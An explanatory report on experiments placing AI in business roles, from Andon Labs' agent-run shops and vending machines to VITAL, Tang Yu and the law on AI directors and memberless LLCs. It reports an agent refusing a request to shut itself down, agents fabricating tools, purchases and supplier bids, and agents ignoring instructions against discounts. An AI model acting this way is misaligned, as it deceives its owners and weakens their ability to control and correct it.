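# Experiments placing AI in executive and business-owner roles

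## What does putting an AI in charge of a business mean?

Since 2014, companies and researchers have given software top business jobs normally held by people. An investment firm announced an algorithm with a vote on its board, a games company named a program chief executive, and since 2025 language models have run vending machines, shops, a café and small online companies. Most of the recent systems are AI agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that work in a loop and use tools such as email, web search and payments to act over many steps. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an account of an office shop that the company's model Claude ran in 2025, the economic value of such models depends on how long they can work without a person stepping in, and a small shop is a good first test of that.

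Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that began in 2023 and works from San Francisco and Stockholm. It tests AI agents and runs experimental businesses with them. According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, its main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models perform on their own. The company also has a commercial interest in autonomous businesses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a whole company over to agents.

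That interest is a reason to discount the founders' more confident remarks. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco shop except marketing. But Andon Labs also publishes a good deal that weakens its sales pitch. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in technology companies' offices, concluded that the agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves".

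### Titles, votes, operation and ownership

A headline about an "AI CEO" can describe four different arrangements: the software may hold a title, advise or vote, run the business from day to day, or own it.

| Role of the software | Who sets the goal | Who approves spending | Who bears losses | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a title | Directors and managers | The same people | Shareholders | Directors, by withdrawing the title |
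| Advises or votes | The board | A majority of the board | Shareholders or investors | The board, by ignoring or removing it |
| Operates day to day | The owner, in the instructions | The software up to a limit, the owner beyond it | The owner, and creditors if the business fails | The owner, or the firm that supplies the model |
| Owns the business | The software | The software | The software's own funds, then creditors | Nobody with an owner's rights; perhaps a court or the model's supplier |

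An executive title is weak evidence that an AI is in charge of a business. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, could call a program its "rotating CEO" without letting it approve any payments. A vote gives an AI more power than a title does, but how much depends on the other votes. If Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave its algorithm one vote among several, the algorithm could change an outcome only when the human board members disagreed, and people still chose what to vote on.

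In most of the recent experiments, an AI operates a business. Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, the San Francisco shop. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card, and Luna had $100,000 to work with. The two full-time workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. So if the shop fails, Luna has nothing of its own to lose, while Andon Labs still owes the rent and the wages.

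It is less clear who makes the decisions at Andon Market. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, says its shops and cafés have no human decision-makers. An SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, wrote that people still have to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions, and one of the clerks felt that he was almost running the store himself, next to "an AI that has a checklist". *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that the agent recommended a worker's dismissal and that people reviewed it and carried it out, although newspapers announced in August 2026 that an AI boss had fired the worker.

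These accounts can all be true. An agent may propose nearly every decision while a person holds a veto, so it matters how often the person uses it. Press reports rarely give that number. The vending-machine report gives one example, in which a human reviewer stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms. The same report attributes "all business decisions" to the agents but, two pages later, mentions that staff regularly intervened.

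AI ownership of a business is rarer than headlines suggest. An AI that owned a business would keep the profits, and no shareholder could dismiss it. Skyfall AI, another start-up, wants to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, according to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Skyfall would own the business, and its AI would run much of it, from pricing to finance. The instructions for Anthropic's office shop began with the words "You are the owner of a vending machine", but they did not give the AI legal ownership.

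Whether an AI operator can be stopped depends on who controls the account it runs on. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at *Fortune* try out a purchasing agent called Vendo. One of them asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a person, and it refused, which by Lichtenberg's account visibly gave Petersson pause. The refusal is probably less alarming than it sounds, because a human shop manager would not resign at a visitor's request either, and Andon Labs could presumably have switched Vendo off regardless. It would be more concerning if an agent refused the company that runs it, but as of August 2025 Andon Labs had not seen any of its vending agents do so.

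### "Reorder cola" and "make as much money as you can"

For an agent stocking a small shop's fridge, "reorder cola when ten cans are left" is a bounded task, a job with a defined end and scope. The agent counts the cans, places an order when ten are left, and is finished until next time. A simple stock program from the 1990s could do this, and anyone can check the work by opening the fridge.

"Make as much money as you can" is an open-ended profit goal, because no amount of profit completes it and it sets few limits on the means. An agent given this goal has to set its own subgoals. It must decide, for example, whether to sell cola or use the shelf for something more profitable, what to charge for a can in a heatwave, and whether to pay someone to hand out leaflets. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days into its job, the agent Luna listed relationships with local artists, consignment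 deals (the shop pays the artist only once a piece sells) and a book club among the subgoals it had picked. It may take months to find out whether a book club was a good idea. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the models also have to think up the business itself, and one of them opened a site called Same Day Funeral Programs.

The agent also has to weigh today's income against what comes later. In the vending-machine report, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "happy hour" that sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, which meant the shop would receive $1,000 and owe $50,000 in goods. The agent called this "an incredible business investment", then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so the shop received nothing. Judged only by that day's cash, the deal might have looked good until the last step, but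 the goods owed made it terrible. After a question about its finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for help and ended up cancelling the happy-hour orders. The cola rule leaves little room for this kind of mistake because it involves no trade-off between now and later.

A shop can earn more by dishonest or illegal means. It can tell a supplier about a cheaper rival offer that does not exist, take payment for goods it cannot deliver, or agree with the shop next door to keep prices up, which is price collusion and illegal in most countries. The instruction "Make as much money as you can" rules out none of these, and an owner who tried to list every forbidden trick would surely miss some. The agent therefore has to know where the limits are and respect them even when doing so costs money, which a model might fail to do even if it knows the limits.

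Human managers also get vague instructions, but they know from years of experience what is normal, and if they act badly they can lose their job or reputation or, in serious cases, go to prison. An owner who gives an AI agent the same vague instruction relies on the model's training and whatever controls surround it.

### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot send an email, pay a bill or recall what happened yesterday. Other software does those things for it, in roughly the following cycle.

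Each cycle begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. For the office shop, Anthropic included the goal of making a profit, the starting balance, a warning that a balance below zero meant bankruptcy, and the hourly fee for human help with restocking. Then an event occurs, such as a customer's message asking for cola. The software passes the prompt and the message to the model, which writes a request to use a tool, for example to check the stock list. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, perhaps an email to a wholesaler. This happens thousands of times over weeks. In larger set-ups, several agents share the work. Andon Labs' shops and cafés have a lead agent, with others under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

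The model affects the world only through its tool requests, and what it writes about its actions can be wrong. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it filled Amazon shopping carts through an internal script, though Andon Labs had given it no such tool. When the employee pressed for the script's name and inputs, the agent supplied them.

Memory is the other weak point. A model can take into account only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and the full history of a business can easily exceed this limit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, producing a record many millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). Agents therefore save notes to look up later, which works only if the notes are true and the agent consults them at the right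 moment. Vendo, swamped with requests from the journalists, recorded purchases that it had not made. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna recommended dismissing the shop worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, only after being reminded of a policy that it had written and then forgotten.

The tools, notes, checklists and software around a model make up its scaffolding, which programmers now often call a "harness". *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) uses that word for OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. Better scaffolding can make the same model much more capable, so a failed trial may reflect the scaffolding as much as the model. Anthropic thought that many of its AI shopkeeper's mistakes were due to its scaffolding.

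An owner can also keep real control through the scaffolding. The second version of OpenClaw, from August 2026, has role-based permissions, approval steps and an audit record. If the payment software blocks anything above $200 without a person's consent, the model cannot spend $300 on its own, however good its reasons seem. The same limit in the system prompt works only if the model follows it, and models do not always follow instructions. Andon Labs found that its vending agents gave out discounts after being explicitly told not to.

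### Three tests

The trials differ a great deal in size and set-up, but it is possible to ask the same three things about each of them.

Whether the business makes money should be judged by its profit after all costs, including the cost of running the model, which takes the place of a manager's salary. Sales figures and early enthusiasm are poor substitutes. In May 2026, two weeks after an AI agent took over Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that by November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the bill for the model's tokens matched or exceeded the revenue. In a simulation the money is imaginary, so a good balance shows skill at the simulated business, which may or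 may not carry over to a real one.

An AI in charge of a business needs to stay reliable when people try to trick it and when it has many tasks at once. Andon Labs' office machines usually faced several deliberate attempts a day to make them fail or misbehave, a practice called red teaming, mostly from amused employees of technology companies. Ordinary customers are gentler, so a machine that fails in such an office might do better elsewhere. But an open-ended profit goal also tends to create many tasks at once. After the Vendo trial, Petersson acknowledged that the agent is "really good" with a single task, but that with a hundred at once "it gets a bit overwhelmed", as Lichtenberg reported.

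An AI running a business can be judged on whether it acts legally and honestly. Vendo did well on this with the *Fortune* journalists. It refused to buy firearms and turned down a request backed by a forged letter on hotel stationery. In both cases a stranger wanted something improper, and the agent lost little by refusing. Staying honest is harder when dishonesty serves the agent's own goal. In a simulated year of competition between vending businesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

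## What did the announced AI executives do?

Years before anyone let a language model run a shop, several companies announced that software had joined their board or become their chief executive. The software mostly did narrow tasks, such as scoring possible investments for people to decide on, or processing leave requests and sending reminders. None of these companies seems to have given its system a budget or an open-ended profit goal.

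### VITAL and the "equal vote"

On 13 May 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures (DKV) announced that a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) had joined its board. DKV invested in young companies working on age-related disease and regenerative medicine, where most projects fail. According to DKV's *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), VITAL used machine learning to find financing trends in databases of such companies and predict which investments would succeed.

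The program scanned a company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. Much of this information was incomplete because private companies often don't publish it. The programmers worked around the gaps with fuzzy logic, a method that uses degrees of truth instead of only true or false. The first version covered only regenerative medicine.

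Aging Analytics, a British research agency, licensed VITAL to DKV on 5 May 2014, eight days before the announcement. The agency had acquired the program that March, and the Center for Biogerontology and Regenerative Medicine had helped to develop it. *Appointing AI to your board* (2014), an article in Governance Intelligence, a trade magazine for company secretaries, reported that the centre was in Moscow and that Dmitry Kaminskiy, the senior partner who headed DKV's board, had co-founded it. DKV's release mentioned neither fact. Kaminskiy praised VITAL's "unbiased, analytical, unemotional decisions", but he had an obvious interest in the program's reputation.

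DKV wrote that its partners had given VITAL "an equal vote on investment decisions" to signal their long-term goal of letting it allocate a portfolio by itself. Business Insider reported that VITAL would be the board's sixth member and vote like the others, but Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* described the equal vote as something expected in the future.

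If the board did count six equal votes and treat a tie as a no, VITAL could have blocked some investments but could not have pushed through one that the five human partners had rejected. Its vote would have changed the outcome only if the partners split three to two in favour, when a no from VITAL would have created a tie and stopped the deal. If they split three to two against, a yes from VITAL would also have created a tie, and the deal would still have failed. If Kaminskiy, as chairman, had a casting vote, he would have decided any tie instead.

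Kaminskiy doesn't seem to have had a formal count of votes in mind. When the technology blog BetaBeat asked whether some people and a computer would sit around a table, he answered, "No, don't take it literally." In the same interview, quoted by Gizmodo, he said the investors would discuss VITAL's analysis before deciding. They called it an equal member because they expected its analysis to be "probably the most important one". Kaminskiy told Governance Intelligence that the other board members might also suggest a type of company for VITAL to consider.

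DKV's Charles Groome told Business Insider that the goal "is actually to draw attention developing it as an independent decision maker". The printed quote is garbled, but he seems to have meant that DKV wanted attention for its plan to make VITAL independent one day. He added that the program was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

Three years later, Kaminskiy described the arrangement again in an interview with *Nikkei Asian Review*. "We treat it as a member of our board with observer status," he said, adding that the board had agreed not to make any "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". Appier, a Taiwanese technology company whose chief data scientist also appears in the article, reposted it as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*.

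These two remarks can both be true. An observer has no vote, but the voting members can agree not to invest unless the program recommends the deal. That rule would give the program's negative verdicts more force than one vote in six, though the members could drop it whenever they like.

A veto suited what VITAL could apparently do. By Kaminskiy's account, the team failed to find patterns that made a company likely to succeed but did find some that were good at predicting failure. Such a tool is useful for rejecting bad candidates but much less useful for picking good ones. It fell well short of the program advertised in the 2014 announcement, which was supposed to predict successful investments.

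### Did VITAL make good investments?

In the 2017 interview, Kaminskiy said he believed the fund would have gone under without VITAL because the fund would have invested in "overhyped projects", but he didn't name any. DKV appears never to have published an investment record for the program, with returns or a list of the companies VITAL rejected, so nobody outside the firm can check his claim.

Even if the companies were named, avoided failures would be weak evidence of VITAL's skill. Around 96% of drugs fail in clinical trials, according to the article, so a program that advised against every company would usually be right. To demonstrate that skill, DKV would have to show that the companies VITAL advised against did worse than the others it assessed.

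By the time of the announcement, DKV had already used VITAL to inform two investment decisions, on Pathway Pharmaceuticals in Hong Kong and InSilico Medicine in Baltimore. DKV had licensed the program only eight days earlier, so either it made both decisions very quickly or it had used VITAL before licensing it. The two companies were partners, and both used software to analyse biological data, so the investments were hardly independent. InSilico became one of the better-known companies using AI to discover drugs, but that is only one good pick, and DKV never explained how much VITAL contributed to it.

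Kaminskiy also said the fund moved entirely into longevity companies because the program's analysis showed better odds there. But DKV already described itself in May 2014 as focused on age-related disease and regenerative medicine, so the change must either have come before VITAL joined the board or have been fairly small.

Others repeated the claim that VITAL had succeeded. Musyoka (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence In The Boardroom*, quoted the claim that VITAL had saved the fund. Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, told a conference of company directors that the experiment had been "so successful" that a second version was ready to follow, according to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. Finkel's remarks closely follow the *Nikkei* interview, so they probably add no evidence beyond Kaminskiy's own account.

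### Tang Yu, the "rotating CEO"

In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, announced that Tang Yu had become rotating CEO of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. NetDragon called Tang Yu an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot". In practice, Tang Yu was a realistic computer-generated woman backed by the company's management software. The Hong Kong-listed parent company kept its human chief executive.

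"Rotating CEO" usually means that senior managers take turns as chief executive for a fixed term while the board stays in place, as at some Chinese companies, most famously Huawei. There is little sign of rotation at NetDragon. According to Meta-Guide's *NetDragon's Four Year Experiment with Tang Yu as China's Only Virtual CEO*, an unsourced history of the appointment, Tang Yu was still in the post in April 2026, with no successor. NetDragon has described the job more narrowly, as rotating CEO "of organizational affairs and strategic execution".

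The company promised that Tang Yu would streamline work processes, raise the quality and speed of work, provide real-time data for everyday decisions, and improve risk management. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* (Cheng, 2022) reported that after about four months, Tang Yu and the other "AI employees" were filling out paperwork and managing 90% of leave reviews. When the data showed that someone was working long hours or performing less well, Tang Yu would talk to the employee "in a caring way" and send a report to that person's managers.

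Cheng also reported NetDragon's totals for the AI team, which had dealt with more than 300,000 pending matters, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and completed around 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. Almost all of this work is clerical. Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, told Cheng that Tang Yu still needed a long period of data collection before it could learn and decide independently.

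In April 2024, when Tang Yu won an industry award as China's best virtual employee, NetDragon again reported over 300,000 approvals and nearly 500,000 reminders, the same totals as sixteen months earlier. They should have grown a lot in that time if the system had kept working at anything like its earlier pace. Meta-Guide dates the same figures to August 2022 or before, when Tang Yu was still an AI "vice president". If that is right, they describe work the software did before it got the top title and don't show what the promotion changed.

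In the same award notice, NetDragon credited Tang Yu's team with mentoring "over 40,000 colleagues annually", but the group had 5,135 employees at the end of 2022. Meta-Guide describes the figure as 40,000 training attendances a year, or about eight per employee, which is believable for short online courses.

Documents for shareholders name people in every position of authority. NetDragon's *Annual Report 2022* lists Liu Luyuan as chief executive, "in charge of overall management", and his brother Liu Dejian as chairman. Their cousin Zheng Hui was chairman and legal representative of the Fujian subsidiary. A Chinese company's legal representative can sign for the company and bind it, so a person had legal authority over the subsidiary the whole time that Tang Yu supposedly headed it.

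Zheng Hui died in 2023, and Tang Yu didn't take over his powers. NetDragon's *Annual Report* for 2023 again lists Liu Luyuan as chief executive. All nine directors listed in March 2025 were people, according to NetDragon's *Announcement of Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, and the Liu brothers were the controlling shareholders. By May 2026, the *Management Team* page on NetDragon's website listed Zheng Yicheng as representative and "chief executive director" of the Fujian subsidiary and did not mention Tang Yu.

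### Did the appointment raise NetDragon's share price?

In March 2023 *The Hustle*, a business newsletter, ran an article on automating the CEO that drew attention to NetDragon's shares. Other outlets soon repeated the story. Business Insider reported that the shares had risen 10% in six months and beaten the Hang Seng, the index of the largest companies listed in Hong Kong. WN Hub's *Shares of China's NetDragon Websoft have risen in price* reported a 7% gain since the appointment. Game World Observer's *NetDragon Websoft shares surge after appointing an AI CEO* (2023) made the strongest claim, that the appointment had helped raise the price.

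A rise of 7% or 10% in half a year is not unusual for a single company's shares, and beating an index over such a period doesn't show what caused the gain. The comparison with the market also depends a good deal on the start date, because the Hang Seng fell by about a quarter between late August and the end of October 2022 and had regained most of the loss by March 2023.

Other events are more likely to have moved NetDragon's share price. In the same month it appointed Tang Yu, the company declared a special dividend of HK$0.50 a share, about 3% of its share price of roughly HK$16. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors became keen on companies with any connection to AI. Tang Yu may have helped NetDragon look like such a company, but that would be an effect of the publicity rather than of anything the software did as a manager.

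The good news ended within weeks. NetDragon's shares fell when it published its 2022 results in late March, as Young (2023) reported. Revenue had grown 26% in the first half of the year and then shrunk by 1.5% in the second half, which included Tang Yu's first four months. The annual figures went on getting worse:

| Year | Revenue (RMB million) | Profit for NetDragon's shareholders (RMB million) |
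|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,036 | 1,062 |
| 2022 | 7,866 | 834 |
| 2023 | 7,101 | 550 |
| 2024 | 6,047 | 311 |

Tang Yu's work, such as approving leave requests, had little to do with these results, so blaming it for them would be as unfair as crediting it with the rise in early 2023. NetDragon's overseas education business, which sells electronic classroom displays, lost sales when governments' pandemic money for schools ran out. The games business had a poor 2022, which the company attributed to Covid, and a one-off tax charge of RMB335 million cut the 2024 profit.

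According to Meta-Guide, NetDragon's shares peaked at about HK$23 during the enthusiasm for AI and had fallen to between HK$8 and HK$10 by April 2026. Operating profit, however, rose 48% in the second half of 2025, which NetDragon (2026) attributed to cost optimisation.

AI may well have helped NetDragon with more routine work, such as art production. The share of its art production tasks that used AI rose from 14% in the first quarter of 2023 to 58% in the fourth, and the company reported savings in working hours. Those tools are much more likely than Tang Yu to have affected profits.

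### Tieto, Dictador, IHC and Samruk-Kazyna

At least four other organisations have announced similar appointments, with rather different powers.

In October 2016, the Finnish IT company Tieto appointed an AI system called Alicia T to the leadership team of a new unit for data-driven businesses. The team ranked well below the company's board. Managers could ask the system questions in ordinary language, and Tieto said Alicia T would be able to vote. Tieto does not seem to have reported any decision that Alicia T's vote changed.

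Dictador, a rum brand with roots in Colombia, named a humanoid robot called Mika its chief executive in 2022. Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that made the robot Sophia, built it. Mika gave interviews and speeches, and its reported duties included finding possible clients and choosing artists to design bottles. Human executives still made the major decisions, and Mika probably had the least power of the four systems despite having the grandest title.

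The Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC introduced Aiden Insight in February 2024 as an "AI board observer", a role with no vote. It was meant to analyse data, assess risks and follow market trends for the directors. Its technology came from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with the same chairman as IHC, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, formally went further than any of them. The fund controls much of the country's oil, uranium and railway industry. In October 2025 it gave SKAI, a system trained on the fund's internal documents and past decisions, a voting seat on its board. The vote may not have legal standing, and, as with VITAL, a single vote gives SKAI little power in practice.

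### Publicity or real work?

Sceptics called these appointments publicity from the beginning. Gizmodo wrote in 2014 that DKV was probably seeking media attention. The lawyer Goyal, in *Hong Kong VC firm appoints AI to Board of Directors*, left open whether the appointment was a "clever marketing ploy" and noted that directors have oversight duties VITAL was never designed to perform. The investment blogger emergingmarketskeptic, in *NetDragon Websoft*, called Tang Yu a "PR stunt" and linked it to the company's plan to list its overseas education business in the United States.

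The strongest evidence for this view is that the people making the announcements often had AI to sell. Aging Analytics launched VITAL when DKV announced VITAL's board seat, and expected to license the program to other funds. NetDragon develops digital humans, and a company vice president gave a speech on how to use them when Tang Yu received its award. Tieto sold data services, Hanson Robotics made robots, and G42 was in the AI business. Samruk-Kazyna is the exception, although Kazakhstan's government was promoting AI heavily at the time.

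Even if the appointments were publicity stunts, the software did real work. DKV's partners apparently read VITAL's analysis before they invested, and NetDragon's software processed the forms. According to the *Nikkei* article, hedge funds and investment banks had used AI to analyse risk well before DKV, without announcing it. Plenty of companies also use software to approve leave. The work was ordinary and probably useful, but it made news because of the software's title, which the work didn't require.

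An executive title would have meant more if the software had ever overruled the people around it. VITAL comes closest. Kaminskiy's rule would have stopped the partners from buying something they wanted, and his comments about overhyped projects imply that this happened, though no named example confirms it. NetDragon has not described any strategic decision made by Tang Yu.

The most serious power that NetDragon claims to have delegated is over its own staff. Tang Yu's team completed around 1,300 rewards and demerits, and a demerit may affect an employee's pay or promotion. In its published accounts, NetDragon does not explain whether the software only applied fixed rules, such as those on lateness, or judged people's work. It also does not say whether a manager checked each case first.

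## Can an AI legally direct or own a company?

Neither VITAL nor Tang Yu could legally have been a director. Delaware, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and mainland China do not allow software to serve as a company director, though a board in any of these places can let software do much of its work. Ownership is less settled, because a law professor has argued since 2014 that US law already allows a company to have no human owners and to follow a program's decisions.

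### Who may be a director

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The Delaware Code requires a corporation's board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. A company can't be a director there, even though it is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Software is neither a natural person nor a legal person.

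The United Kingdom is less strict. Under section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs "at least one director who is a natural person", and its other directors may be companies. Parliament passed a near-total ban on companies serving as directors in 2015, but it has not taken effect, according to *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a guide by the law firm Burness Paull. A program could in practice make the decisions of a company that sits on another company's board. But if the company on the board is British, it must have a human director of its own, who answers for what it does.

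Hong Kong also requires most private companies to have "at least one director who is a natural person", and bars companies from the boards of public companies. Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Corporate directorship* explains that the registrar can order a company to appoint a human director. Ignoring the order is an offence, with a fine of HK$100,000 plus up to HK$2,000 for each day the offence continues. The rule took effect in March 2014, about ten weeks before Deep Knowledge Ventures announced VITAL's board seat. The firm had human partners on its board, so it presumably complied, but VITAL could not legally have been an additional director.

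Mainland Chinese law has a similar effect. Article 178 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) bars anyone who lacks full capacity for civil conduct, the ability to make legally binding decisions for oneself, from serving as a director or senior manager. Because the rule covers senior managers, it is harder to legally appoint software as chief executive there than in Delaware. Article 10 reserves the post of legal representative for "a director or manager who represents a company to execute corporate affairs", so Tang Yu could not have held that post either.

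### What a board can hand over

In all four places, a board can take a program's advice or let the program "observe" its meetings. This needs no special law because an observer has none of a director's legal powers.

A Delaware board can also delegate daily work. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's business shall be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so software could choose suppliers and set prices within limits that the directors have approved. But the board must make some decisions itself, such as approving a merger before shareholders vote on it.

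Directors keep their duties when they delegate work. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and Hong Kong law sets a similar standard of care. In China, directors and senior managers owe duties of loyalty and diligence, which the 2023 law spelled out in more detail, according to *Company Law*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court held that directors may trust competent people below them to a reasonable extent but must still supervise the work.

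The same reasoning should apply to an AI agent. A director who approves all of an agent's proposals without reading them isn't exercising independent judgment, while one who sets spending limits, reads the reports and rejects some proposals has a much better defence. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but legislators wrote that protection with people in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers an agent's advice.

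There is also a practical reason the duties can't pass to software. If a director breaks them, the company can sue for its losses and a court may ban the director from running companies, but neither penalty would work on an AI agent.

### A company with no human members

Most small American companies are limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, realised that members could use this contract to put a program in control of the company.

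Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with money. Bitcoin allows a program to hold and spend funds without a bank account in anybody's name, and one of the essay's examples was software managing a network of vending machines. To give such a program legal powers as well, Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

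1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property that restricts its use, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC could then buy a house or sign a lease, and no person inside it would have the right to overrule the program. The LLC would still have to obey the law, and the state could sue or dissolve it. The program wouldn't need to be sophisticated. Bayern suggests a simple online service that brokers cloud computing, with a lawyer on retainer because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses it by default.

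Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Under the uniform LLC act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Even if that reading is wrong, dissolution only starts the winding-up process, which can take years, and the LLC continues to exist in the meantime.

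Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not accept an LLC with no members. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer reasoned that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replied that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute, and that New York's own rules on dissolution let an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia allows an LLC to start with none.

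Scherer probably has the better argument about what legislators intended. Laws that allow a gap in membership mostly help lawyers who set up companies for later buyers, or heirs whose relative was the only member. Letting a company operate without members permanently goes much further. But Bayern is persuasive about what would happen in practice. A memberless LLC might make thousands of ordinary deals before anyone challenged it, and a judge would be reluctant to undo them all.

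Bayern also suggests ways around the fourth step. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Alternatively, an LLC could have 1,000 members who barely know one another and require 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, and the software stays in control. Only one state would have to accept such a structure, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

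Other lawyers accepted the argument but disliked its consequences. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) wrote that Bayern had "demonstrated" how anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood, and warned that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea.

Nobody seems to have openly put an AI in control of a memberless LLC, and no court appears to have ruled on the idea. One of Scherer's objections was that it had never happened. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that such structures "already work today", but he was talking about what the law allows. Operating agreements are private, so a memberless LLC could exist without the public knowing.

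The nearest real examples are companies built on blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single party controls. Reyes (2021) wrote in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely through code. Wyoming's 2021 law allowed "algorithmically managed" companies, but they still had members.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

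When Luna orders stock for Andon Market, the supplier can demand payment from the company behind the shop. The law generally treats an AI agent as the company's tool, even though "agent" in law usually means a person or firm that acts for another. For about 25 years, American e-commerce statutes have recognised contracts that software makes without a human checking each one. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

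It is harder to say when a company can get out of a deal that its AI agent made by mistake. Courts often refuse to enforce a deal if one side knew that the other had made a serious mistake about its terms, which might protect a shop whose agent sells $50 of credit for $1. But a test based on knowledge can be difficult to apply to software. In 2020 Singapore's highest court refused to cancel, on grounds of mistake, trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It based its decision on what the programmer knew when writing the trading program. That test suits a program with fixed rules much better than a language model that offers discounts nobody programmed.

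If an agent sets an illegal price, the company may be fined and individuals penalized. In 2016 the British competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The sellers used repricing software to carry out the agreement. One of Trod's directors accepted a five-year ban from running companies.

People had made that agreement, and the software only applied it. If two AI agents agreed on prices by email without their owners' knowledge, the companies could still be held liable, because they had let the agents set prices and had kept the profits. Convicting a person would be much harder, because a prosecutor generally has to prove what that person knew or intended.

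The employer is responsible for a dismissal, so an Andon Market worker claiming unlawful dismissal would sue Andon Labs, whatever Luna recommended. Software suppliers may also be liable. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied software that employers used to screen candidates. European data protection law generally restricts making decisions that seriously affect people, probably including most dismissals, without human involvement.

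### Delaware's proposed AI company

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was planning a "sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed, for AI agents in corporate governance. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager.

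*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) described the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but under the draft each AIC would be owned by a single member, either a person or a Delaware business. That member would choose the agent and could close the company at any time. If the member disappeared, the AIC would dissolve, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. One AIC couldn't own another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC could own one. If Bayern is right about memberless LLCs, software might therefore own an AIC indirectly, although a state committee would first have to approve the applicant.

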